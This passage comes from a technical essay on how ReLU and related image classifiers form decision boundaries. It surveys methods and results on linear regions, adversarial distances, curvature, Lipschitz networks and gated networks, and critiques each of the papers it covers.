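3. For each region, it computes the linear formula up to that layer and substitutes it into the sums of the next layer's units. Each of those units now switches along a straight line within the region.
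4. It cuts the region along these lines and repeats the process for every further layer. At the output, the lines where the scores tie are the decision boundary.

Because n lines cross at most n(n − 1)/2 times, the number of regions from one layer grows no faster than the square of its width. SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds for a network with random weights and a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. This network had 8 million parameters only because each unit had 8,002 inputs. On VGG16, a deep convolutional network with 138 million parameters, the method took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions on a machine with eight graphics processors, or roughly 400 times as long per region. Humayun and colleagues had also replaced VGG16's max-pooling layers with simpler ones, so their result is exact only for the altered network.

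How finely a network divides a slice depends more on its architecture than on its size. On the same slice through MNIST, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, and a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. On clothing images, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at many positions, and each position adds another cut.

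Because SplineCam computes the exact boundary line, it can also produce images that lie on it. In a clothing classifier, images from the boundary between tops and trousers had recognisable parts of both. In a digit classifier, some images from the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, and Humayun and colleagues suggest that the boundary there may be in the wrong place. Such images let a person learn something about the classifier without reading its weights. However, every image on the slice is a weighted combination of the three images that define the slice, so the method shows where the network divides these blends and may reveal little about how it treats the photographs it will actually receive.

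A slice can also miss the boundary. In the XOR plane, the line x1 + x2 = 0.2 is a one-dimensional slice on which g never changes. Anyone who looked only along this line would find no boundary, although one passes about 0.2 away. Humayun and colleagues found that the average size of a region varied little between 20 randomly turned slices through the same image, and they suggest that one slice might be enough, but they tested this on five images and measured the size of the regions, not the position of the boundary. Measuring the distance from an image to the boundary requires methods that search in all directions.

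### Exact methods without a slice

If a network has only two inputs, no slice is necessary. In *SkelEx and BoundEx*, Pukowski and Lu (2023) compute each class score as a complete piecewise linear surface over the plane, then compare the surfaces within each tile to find which class scores highest. Joining neighbouring tiles of the same class gives polygons, and a new input can be classified by checking which polygon it lies in. This is about as readable as a decision boundary can be, but the method doesn't scale to images. They estimate that storing the first hidden layer alone takes n₁ × 2^{n₀} corner points for n₁ units and n₀ inputs, which is about 10^{236} per unit for a 784-pixel image.

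Their drawings also contain many regions that have no effect on the boundary, including a third of the regions in the XOR network. Pukowski and Lu suggest that it should be possible to remove these regions and build the smallest surface that gives the same boundary, which would be easier to understand than the network's own surface.

More recent methods improve on SplineCam mainly by covering more. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) survey them in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. Gaines and Bi start from one region and move to its neighbours, then to theirs, until none are left. Masden's (2025) method also records how all the regions fit together, including the edges and corners they share. Lezeau and colleagues' (2026) method returns connected regions as explicit unions of polytopes. A complete list is better than a slice for ruling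 out, for example, a second, separate area of a class. But the time needed to list every region grows at least in proportion to the number of regions, and Gaines and Bi still call the exact calculation intractable for most networks.

### How many regions, and does it matter?

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some count gate patterns, while others count areas with the same formula, which gives fewer regions if two neighbouring patterns produce the same A and c. Their example, a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for inputs x and y, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

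The largest possible number of activation patterns grows exponentially with depth, but networks don't seem to come near it. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of patterns in a network with random weights is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. In their experiments, this still roughly held after training. The OpenBox network with two inputs and 22 hidden units is consistent with the bound, since it had 266 regions and 22² is 484.

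The bound is useful for slices, which have only two dimensions, but not for images. The small digit network from the first section has 64 hidden units and 784 inputs, and 64^{784} is vastly larger than 2^{64}, the number of patterns that 64 gates can make. So the bound allows an ordinary image classifier to have an astronomical number of regions, only a tiny fraction of which could contain a training image.

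As a network grows, a slice contains more polygons, but the typical polygon doesn't get more complicated. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. On a slice, the network in effect has two inputs, so the regions should have at most about four sides on average. Humayun and colleagues measured an average of four corners in each of the four digit and clothing networks they compared.

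Counting a ReLU network's linear regions exactly is hard even for small architectures. Stargalla and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, a computer can quickly tell whether a network has more than one region, but counting the regions is #P-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two hidden layers, even checking for more than one region is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that can tell, for every such network, whether it computes only a linear function.

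A high region count doesn't imply a complicated boundary, though. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, studied networks with d inputs and a single hidden layer of d units. Leaving aside special cases such as parallel weights, such a network has 2^d regions but can produce only d different boundaries, counting two boundaries as the same if one can be stretched, sheared or moved to give the other.

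We can see why by using the units' sums as coordinates y₁ to y_d. After rescaling, the boundary is the set where a sum of terms ±max(0, y_i) equals 1, so its shape depends only on how many of the signs are plus. With two inputs there are two shapes. Two plus signs give the three-piece boundary with corners at (1,0) and (0,1), and one plus sign gives a boundary with a single corner. With 784 inputs and 784 hidden units there are 2^{784} regions but only 784 shapes. Knowing the coordinates and the signs would help someone understand such a boundary far better than having the complete list of regions, even though the list is just as exact.

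### Rewriting the network as a tree

Caglar Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) shows, more optimistically, that every neural network is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers, and people usually consider small trees easy to understand.

A decision tree for a ReLU network checks whether each unit is on, one unit at a time. Each path through these checks fixes all the gates, and therefore A and c, so one last comparison gives the class. In the XOR network, the tree first checks whether x1 + x2 is above 0. If it isn't, the class is 0. If it is, the tree checks whether the sum is above 1, then compares it with 1½ if so and with ½ if not. A person can follow this tree to predict the network's output for any input.

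The digit network also has an equivalent tree, but each path through it has up to 64 questions. Every question compares a weighted sum of all 784 pixels with a threshold, so it takes 785 numbers to write down. The weights in the second layer's questions also depend on the answers to the first 32. A single path with 64 questions and ten class scores therefore takes about 58,000 numbers, while the entire network has about 26,500 parameters. Small trees are easy to understand because their paths are short and their questions are about things like a patient's age. Aytekin's equivalence is correct, but it guarantees neither of these properties. Some architectures with gates are designed to produce trees that stay small.

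In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) prove that a similar conversion turns any deep ReLU network into one with three hidden layers that computes the same function, if we allow infinite weights. The first layer computes which side of each region's edges the input is on, and the second uses this to identify the input's region. The third computes every region's linear formula and subtracts infinity from all except the one for that region.

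They call the resulting network transparent, and each part of it does have a clear job. But it needs units for every region, so the two hidden units of the XOR network become 21. The recipe also searches through the gate patterns, of which there are up to 2^N for N hidden units, although the algorithm skips many of the impossible ones. Where the recipe is practical, we can use it to check whether two networks agree on every input and not just on a test set, because it always produces the same shallow network from two networks with the same function.

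### How hard the questions are for a computer

Maybe nobody needs to read the whole boundary. A person who has just received a decision usually wants the answer to a narrower question, such as what would have to change to get a different decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing kinds of models by how much computation it takes to answer such questions about them. A kind of model that requires more computation than another counts as less interpretable. The inputs are lists of zeros and ones, and "fast" in the table means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

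| Question about one input | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of input values we must flip to change the class? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that settles the class, whatever the others are? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we keep some values and vary the rest, how many combinations give class 1? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

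The first row is easy to check. For a linear model, we calculate how far each flip would move the score towards the other class, then flip the most effective values first until the class changes. For a decision tree, we count how many values we would have to flip to reach each leaf with a different class, and take the smallest number. Neither method works for a network. ReLU units can act as AND, OR and NOT, so we can build a network that outputs class 1 only if its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. Deciding whether any flips would turn class 0 into class 1 then means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

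The first two questions are harder for a network than for the other two models, and none is easier. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, this supports the common view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Neither linear models nor trees are clearly more interpretable than the other, because the second question is easier for linear models and the third is easier for trees.

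Bassan, Amir and Katz later found in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) that the ranking also depends on whether the question is about one input or all of them. They compared finding a set of input features that determines the prediction for one input with finding a set that determines it for every input. The single-input task is harder for decision trees and neural networks, and the every-input task is harder for linear models.

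Converting a network into a tree doesn't avoid these results. The first question can be answered quickly for a tree, but only relative to the tree's size, and the tree for a 64-unit network can have far too many leaves to write down.

These worst-case results imply that no method is fast on every network, and their proofs use networks that encode logical puzzles. Networks trained on photographs may be much easier to analyze. The boots-and-bags network has at most 1,024 regions, so a computer could find the nearest boundary point to any image by checking each region. The results also don't rule out finding approximate answers that are good enough, or training a network to have few regions.

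Complexity theory also measures how hard an explanation is to compute, not how hard it is to understand. For a linear classifier with 784 weights, a computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of pixels that determines the class, but if that set contains 300 pixels scattered across the image, a reader learns little from it.

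## How near and how curved the boundary is, and how training shapes it

A slice shows the boundary exactly, but in only two of the hundreds or thousands of directions in which an image can change. To understand how a network treats an image, we also want to know how far away the boundary is in the other directions, how sharply it bends, and how training put it there.

### Why a flat map distorts the boundary

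Projecting the whole input space onto a plane shows more than a slice does, but Paiton and colleagues list three faults with this method. Different inputs can land on the same point, the distances between inputs change, and a point on the plane can't be traced back to a unique input.

A flat map can show a point on the boundary when it is actually far from it. Suppose class 1 is the inside of a ball in three dimensions, so the boundary is a sphere. If we project straight down, the sphere covers a whole disc. The centre of the ball is as far from the boundary as a class 1 point can be, but it lands on the same spot as the top and bottom of the sphere, so the map puts it on the boundary. More sophisticated projections also distort distances, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while in 784 dimensions 785 points can.

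Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, accept that a map must distort something and try to keep what matters to the classifier. They take evenly spaced points p₀, p₁, …, p_n on the straight line between two images x and y, and define the distance between the images as roughly

d(x, y) ≈ Σ [ (1 − λ)·J(f(p_{k−1}), f(p_k)) + λ·‖p_{k−1} − p_k‖ ]

J measures how much the class probabilities change from one point to the next, and λ sets the weight given to ordinary distance. If the line leaves a class and re-enters it, both crossings add to the distance, so two separate areas of the same class stay apart on the map.

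The method colours the map by laying a grid over it, constructing an input for each grid point as a weighted average of points fitted to the data, and running the network on these inputs. In a toy example, the map showed a small island of one class around a single training point, a sign of overfitting. The map is good for spotting such oddities, but its coloured border shows the network's boundary only among the constructed averages, and a distance on the map can't be converted into a change in pixels.

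### Measuring the distance in many directions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that it crosses the decision boundary. The length of the smallest such change is the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues repeat the search for it in new directions:

1. Starting from an image x, they look for a small change δ₁ that makes the network misclassify it. The search minimises 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability, and κ sets the penalty for long changes.
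2. They search again, but allow only changes at right angles to δ₁, which gives δ₂. Then they look for a change at right angles to both, and so on, up to 50 directions.
3. They pick 100 random mixtures of these directions and follow each one to the boundary, halving the interval that contains it until they have located the crossing.

The search may miss the shortest change, so the distances it finds are upper bounds. Every changed image must also keep its pixel values between 0 and 1. Some earlier studies ensured this by clipping values outside this range, but clipping rotates the direction of the change. When Paiton and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 digit images, no pair of directions was still at right angles.

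They applied their own method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger, related WideResNet-70-16. For each design, they compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They chose 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

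Paiton and colleagues report the networks' accuracy after moving the images a given distance in each direction. Converted into numbers of images out of 100, these accuracies show how many images ResNet-50 still classifies correctly:

| Distance moved | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
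| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

These are straight-line distances in the 3,072-dimensional space. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each number by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. In the ordinary network, 98 of the 100 images are within 0.25 of the boundary, and 89 are within that distance even in the tenth direction.

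A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries separate an image's class from the others. Moving the image parallel to all nine doesn't change the difference between its class's score and any other, so an exact search would find at most nine directions, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. A slightly inexact search might find more, but the distances would grow quickly. In the ResNets, they grew slowly all the way to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. So the boundary has to bend, or come in many pieces, to be close to an image in so many directions.

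The random mixtures also reached the boundary at similar distances in most cases, although for some images the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either one. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against two older ideas, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. It is good evidence for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. However, Paiton and colleagues counted a mixture only if it reached the boundary at a valid image, which excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network, probably most often those with the longest distances.

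The results are also less clear on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the test images. In the ordinary network's six-dimensional subspaces, 90% of the random mixtures left the range of valid images before reaching the boundary. Digit images are mostly pure black and white, so many of their pixels can only get lighter or only get darker.

### What adversarial training changes

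Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away. The median distance in the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also lowered test accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. The paper's abstract describes the distances as "reducing" after adversarial training, but its measurements show the opposite.

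The two networks have the same architecture and differ in how they were trained, so the comparison supports the claim that training caused the gap. On CIFAR-10 there was only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Also, on MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, the distances varied less between runs than between images.

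They also conclude that training matters much more than architecture. The two ordinary networks had similar distances to the boundary, although one was far larger. But among the adversarially trained networks, the larger one had somewhat greater distances. Both designs are convolutional networks from the same family, so this is weak evidence about architectures in general.

Understanding the boundary requires knowing what a change looks like as well as how long it is. In the ordinary network, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, whereas in the adversarially trained network they became noticeable at about the twentieth. Some of the changes in the adversarially trained network also made more sense. When it mistook altered boats for cars, the alterations had added something like wheels, so a person who sees them learns what the network treats as evidence for "car". However,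 this observation comes from a few examples, and Paiton and colleagues didn't test whether seeing such changes helps anyone predict the network's output.

Adversarial training didn't make the classes on the other side of the boundary more sensible in the same way. The 50 directions around an image usually led to a more even mix of classes after training, which Paiton and colleagues interpret as a weaker link between closeness and meaning. The mix became more even for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger network. For cats, it became more even in one network and less even in the other, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single class.

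### Curvature

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has curvature 0. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, so a boundary in n-dimensional space has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. These describe the bending along n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions.

We can calculate them from F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x), which is zero on the boundary between classes i and j. The gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary. As we move along a curved boundary, this perpendicular turns, and the shape operator is the matrix that gives how fast and which way it turns. In terms of the matrix H of second derivatives of F, it is

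s = −PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ and n = ∇F/‖∇F‖

P removes the component perpendicular to the boundary. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of s, except for one zero eigenvalue in the removed direction. For a sphere of radius r, we can take F(x) = x·x − r². Then H is 2I and ‖∇F‖ is 2r on the sphere, so every principal curvature has size 1/r, matching the sphere's known curvature.

Paiton and colleagues derive the curvatures differently and argue that formulas in earlier papers are wrong. They tested those formulas on spheres, where the correct curvatures are known. One formula, which leaves the gradient at its original length when calculating P, is often very inaccurate. Their criticism of a formula by Poole and colleagues (2016) is less convincing. They report average errors for it of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on spheres of radius 1 in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. These are exactly the errors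 we'd get by including the extra zero in the average, and the formula is correct without it.

Second derivatives can't measure curvature in a ReLU network, because they are zero inside each linear region and don't exist at the corners, where all the bending happens. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained new networks with ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. This change hardly affected accuracy. Their curvature results are about these ELU networks and apply to ReLU networks only by analogy.

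Across 50 test images and ten directions per image, every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary is saddle-shaped. It bends much more within the subspaces found by the adversarial search than within random ones. It also bends more between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most of all near the images. This should make the network's decisions easier to understand, because one linear formula describes them for more of the neighbouring inputs where the boundary is flatter, and similar images can have similar explanations.

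Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the data and also flattened it, so this comparison can't show that flattening the boundary moves it away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the link more directly in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). They trained networks without adversarial examples but penalised the curvature of the loss, and the networks became more robust. That supports a causal effect, although they didn't penalise the curvature of the boundary itself.

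### Boundary volume and accuracy

A boundary that winds back and forth has a larger surface than a smooth one, so its size is another measure of how complicated it is. Burfitt and colleagues call this size the boundary's volume. They estimate it with a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. If we thicken a surface of size A by a small distance ε on both sides, the resulting layer has a volume of about

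V(ε) ≈ 2εA

In a plane, for example, the points within ε of a line of length 3 form a strip with an area of about 6ε. So if we choose random points and count those within ε of the boundary, the count is proportional to the boundary's size. The sampling error does not grow with the number of dimensions.

To check whether a point is that close, Burfitt and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the label changes, the boundary is that close. The method can miss a nearby boundary in another direction, so it gives a lower bound on the number of points near the boundary. They sample 100,000 points from small cubes around the training images, and another 100,000 around places where the boundary crosses a line between two images of different classes.

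They then varied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, the volume near the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. But the volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too strong, since only the volume near the training images roughly follows that pattern, and only in convolutional networks.

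Fully connected networks had no stable pattern. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another. On clothing images, accuracy was highest where this volume was largest. Burfitt and colleagues still find that good accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two measures. This claim is weak because a match is easy to find in two noisy curves when both peaks and dips count as turning points.

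Even the clearer result for convolutional networks is only a correlation. Dropout changes many things about a network, and in most of these experiments the networks with more dropout also trained for longer. To test whether a smaller boundary improves accuracy, an experiment would have to penalise the boundary's size directly while keeping everything else the same.

### What changes in an image that crosses the boundary

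The smallest change that moves an image across the boundary is too small to see, so a person learns almost nothing from it about the two classes. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) instead cross the boundary along a path of realistic images.

The method uses StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates photographs of ImageNet classes from a list of numbers called a style code. It generates 5,000 images for each of several classes and runs them through a ResNet-50 classifier. A linear regression then learns to predict each image's style code from the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. Changing the activations gives a new predicted style code, from which StyleGAN-XL generates a matching image.

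Gradient descent turns a pug into a Chihuahua by adjusting the pug's activations so that the score for "Chihuahua" rises and the score for "pug" falls. A further loss term is meant to preserve the dog's identity. The process stops when the classifier labels the generated image a Chihuahua, or after 2,000 steps. A second program marks the parts of the dog in every image along the way and measures each part's area, brightness, smoothness, shape and angle.

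The classifier's probabilities jumped at the boundary, but the images just before and after the jump looked the same. Over the whole path, the changes were easy to describe. From pug to Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, while the brightness levelled off after the boundary. From border collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

This is more informative than a saliency map, which might highlight a dog's ears without showing whether they should be larger or darker. But the features that change along the path may not be the ones that move the image across the boundary. Chihuahuas in the generated photographs have large ears, so the regression may produce larger ears whenever the activations look more like a Chihuahua's, even if the classifier relies on something else. We would learn more by enlarging only the ears and checking whether the label changes.

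Wehrheim and colleagues analyse only generated images, and the method doesn't yet work for vision transformers. The boundary crossing it shows also depends on the path taken. An image of a pug can be changed in many ways until the network labels it "Chihuahua", and an adversarial change produces that label without making the ears any larger.

### How training puts the boundary in place

In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) give the simplest view of a boundary forming. They trained small, fully connected ReLU networks of different depths on points in a plane and drew both the decision boundary and the lines along which each hidden unit switches on or off.

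When a straight line could separate the training points, the networks almost always learned a nearly straight boundary, even with nine layers. Larger networks had more switching lines, but these formed shells roughly parallel to the boundary. During training, the lines moved away from one another and from the boundary.

A switching line that doesn't cross the boundary can't put a corner in it, but it can create a separate piece of boundary by making the score change direction. In the XOR network, the second unit's switching line never meets the boundary, but without that unit the score would keep rising and the upper boundary line wouldn't exist. Snyder and Vishwanath's conclusion that only switching lines that cross the boundary influence it is therefore not quite right.

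Their theorem allows for this. It states that we can reproduce a ReLU network's label for every input using only the gate patterns that occur on its boundary. The result is a logical circuit, which combines linear classifiers with AND and OR. In the XOR network, the first unit is on at both boundary lines, while the second is off at the lower line and on at the upper one. The two patterns give two linear conditions, and the circuit is

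class 1 if (x1 + x2 ≥ ½) AND (x1 + x2 ≤ 1½)

This is exact and readable. In another two-dimensional example, the method reduced a network with about 700,000 parameters to six linear classifiers joined by OR. The gate patterns on the boundary are difficult to find, however. In two dimensions one can check a fine grid of points, but Snyder and Vishwanath know of no efficient method for many dimensions.

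They did examine partial circuits for networks that separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In one network, which classified every training image correctly but only 78% of the test images, they found a component that had memorised the training set's fours. Replacing it with a newly trained classifier raised test accuracy to 83% and reduced the share of fours on the wrong side of the boundary from 45% to 9%. Because they intervened on the component, the result shows that it affected the boundary in the way they thought. The gain in accuracy is less impressive, because the new classifier was told which images were fours and the original network wasn't.

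The observations about shells describe a few simple cases and don't establish why it happened or whether it happens with photographs. *Hold Me Tight!* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas et al., 2020) studied larger image networks by changing the training data. It measured the distance to the boundary separately in different groups of directions, such as coarse patterns and fine detail. The boundary was close in directions that help to tell the classes apart and far away in the others. When the data was altered so that a feature no longer separated the classes, for example by filtering out fine detail, and the network was trained again, the boundary moved farther away in that feature's direction. This is causal evidence that the features useful for telling classes apart keep the boundary close.

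A linear classifier shows part of the reason. Each training step changes its weights w by a weighted sum of the training images. If no training image varies in a direction v, meaning that x·v = 0 for every training image x, then no step changes w·v. If the weights start at zero, w·v stays at zero, so moving an image along v never changes the output or reaches the boundary. The first-layer weights of a deep network change in the same way, but they start at random values, so the network keeps its initial random sensitivity to v.

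The same study found that the boundary is very sensitive to small shifts in the training images, and that a shift in some directions can make the network suddenly stop responding to changes in other directions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that adversarial training works through this sensitivity, which would explain how small changes to the data can have a large effect on the measured distances.

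*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) tracks the linear regions by counting, throughout training, how many units switch within a small neighbourhood of a point. Long after the networks had fitted the training data, the switching surfaces moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. At about the same time, the networks became more robust to adversarial examples.

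This seems to contradict the planar experiments, in which switching lines moved away from the boundary. Both findings could hold, since surfaces can gather near a boundary and run parallel to it without crossing it. The settings also differ greatly, because this result comes from image classifiers trained for a very long time. Both results are observational. The gathering of regions may make a network robust, or continued growth of the weights may cause both the gathering and the robustness. Distinguishing these explanations would require deliberately pushing the switching surfaces towards the boundary and comparing the result with ordinary training.

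### Networks whose score bounds the distance

In an ordinary network, finding the distance to the boundary takes a search, and the search gives only an upper bound. A 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound without any search. Its score can't change by more than the distance the input moves:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

Suppose a two-class network has a single score f whose sign determines the class. To prove the bound, let y be the boundary point nearest to x, so that f(y) = 0.

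|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

So the distance to the boundary is at least |f(x)|. If an image has a score of 0.3, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter its class. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 was enough to alter the class of 98 of the 100 test images. If a network has a separate 1-Lipschitz score for each class, the difference between two scores can change twice as fast as either score alone, so a lead of 0.3 guarantees a distance of only 0.15.

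A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is, because a chain of steps that never increase distances can't increase them either. A layer's weight matrix meets this condition if its largest singular value is at most 1. ReLU meets it too, but tends to shrink differences too much, so many designs sort pairs of values instead. Sorting is also piecewise linear, so these networks still divide the input space into linear regions.

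The score can badly underestimate the distance. The function f(x) = 0.1x is 1-Lipschitz, and at x = 3 its score is 0.3, but the boundary is 3 away. The bound becomes exact if the gradient has length 1 all along the straight path to the boundary. In that case, the score falls by exactly the distance moved, and the nearest boundary point is

x − f(x)·∇f(x)

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Explainable Properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a loss that favours such gradients. For classes labelled +1 and −1, it is

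mean of f over class −1 − mean of f over class +1 + λ · mean of max(0, m − y·f(x))

where y is the label. The first two terms push the scores of the two classes as far apart as the 1-Lipschitz condition allows. They come from optimal transport, the problem of moving one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. The last term penalises images that are on the wrong side or within the margin m.

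Serrurier and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the gradient points both towards the nearest boundary point and along the route that transport would take to the other class. Following the gradient therefore makes the image look more like the other class, whereas in an ordinary network it would add faint noise. They also found that the gradients make cleaner saliency maps, which agree better with the parts of ImageNet photographs that people consider important. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people can use the maps to predict the network's decisions.

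Limiting the steepness of the score does not limit the boundary's shape. Any ReLU network can be made 1-Lipschitz without changing its boundary by dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value and rescaling the biases to match. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the score changes by the same positive factor everywhere and keeps its sign. *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit arbitrarily complicated boundaries. However, an ordinary network's rescaled scores may be so small that the minimum distance to the boundary they guarantee is useless.

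The drawback appears when we want both high accuracy and useful guarantees. If two images from different classes are 0.4 apart, the line between them has to cross the boundary, so they can't both be correctly classified with scores of 0.3. Such close pairs aren't what limits networks on the CIFAR-10 training set at small distances. Burfitt and colleagues found that any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.22 in some colour value, so they are at least 0.22 apart. For any two classes, we can score an image by taking its distance to the nearest training image of each class and halving the difference. This score is 1-Lipschitz and classifies all the training images in both classes correctly, with scores of at least 0.11. But this method is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does poorly on new photographs.

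The hard part is finding a boundary that classifies new images accurately and stays far from them. Béthune and colleagues show that the settings of the loss control this trade-off, so one can accept a weaker guarantee to gain accuracy. On photographs, 1-Lipschitz networks have generally remained less accurate than unconstrained ones, although larger networks and more training data have narrowed the gap.

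## Networks built from half-spaces and small trees

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have a very complicated boundary. Restricting the pieces that can make up the boundary is a more direct way to make it understandable. If every piece comes from a half-space or a split in a small decision tree, we can at least list the places where the boundary might lie.

### Keeping the gates flat

In a ReLU network, deeper units switch on and off along bent surfaces. *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) proposes the deep linearly gated network (DLGN), in which these surfaces stay flat. A DLGN combines two networks with the same layout, say L hidden layers of m units each.

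The gating network decides which units are on. It has no nonlinearity, so its layers collapse into one matrix:

η_ℓ(x) = W_ℓW_{ℓ−1}…W₁x = V_ℓx

The gate of unit i in layer ℓ is 1 if the i-th entry of V_ℓx is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Each gate is therefore on when x lies in a particular half-space, however deep the unit is.

The value network computes the output. It has its own weights and, in the simplest version, doesn't receive x at all. It starts from a fixed list of numbers u₁, and only the gates connect it with the input:

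h₁ = D₁u₁

h_ℓ = D_ℓU_ℓh_{ℓ−1}

ŷ(x) = u_{L+1}·h_L

D_ℓ has the gates of layer ℓ along its diagonal, as in the formula for a ReLU network. With two classes, the sign of ŷ gives the class.

Multiplying out turns the output into a sum over paths, where a path π picks one unit from each layer:

ŷ(x) = Σ_π f_π(x)·g_π

Here f_π(x) is the product of the gates along the path. It is 1 if the path is open, meaning all its gates are on, and 0 otherwise. The path's value g_π is the product of the value network's weights along it. Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that each path is open on an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden layer, which is always convex. But in a ReLU network, the inputs that open a path can form separate regions. Their example is a small network in which one path is open for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5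 and from 2.5 to 3.5.

A DLGN with four layers of 20 units has 20⁴ = 160,000 paths but only 4 × 20 = 80 gating hyperplanes. *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the path formula to show that every jump in the output lies on one of these 80 hyperplanes. The output depends on x only through the gates, so if we move x without crossing a gating hyperplane, the same paths stay open and their values add up to the same number.

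Because the output is constant between the hyperplanes, the predicted class can change only at a jump. The whole decision boundary therefore consists of pieces of the 80 hyperplanes, and the rows of V₁ to V₄ give their equations. (The score jumps past zero without equalling it, so the boundary here is simply where the predicted class changes.)

A DLGN for XOR needs only one unit in each of two layers. The first gate is on where x1 + x2 − ½ ≥ 0. The second layer multiplies x1 + x2 − ½ by −1 and adds 1, so its gate is on where 1½ − x1 − x2 ≥ 0. If the only path has value 1, the output is 1 between the two lines and 0 elsewhere, and subtracting ½ gives the right signs. Both gating lines are part of the decision boundary, unlike either switching line in the ReLU network for XOR.

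This convenience limits the boundary's shape. A DLGN's boundary has at most m × L directions in total, while a ReLU network's boundary can take a different direction in each linear region it crosses. A DLGN with enough units can still approximate a curved boundary, but a ReLU network may need fewer. Banerjee and colleagues write that they have no insight yet into why bent surfaces might be better than flat ones.

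A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a sigmoid instead, σ(βη), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and gets steeper as β grows. If the sigmoids are kept after training, the jumps become steep slopes, and the boundary may lie slightly off the hyperplanes.

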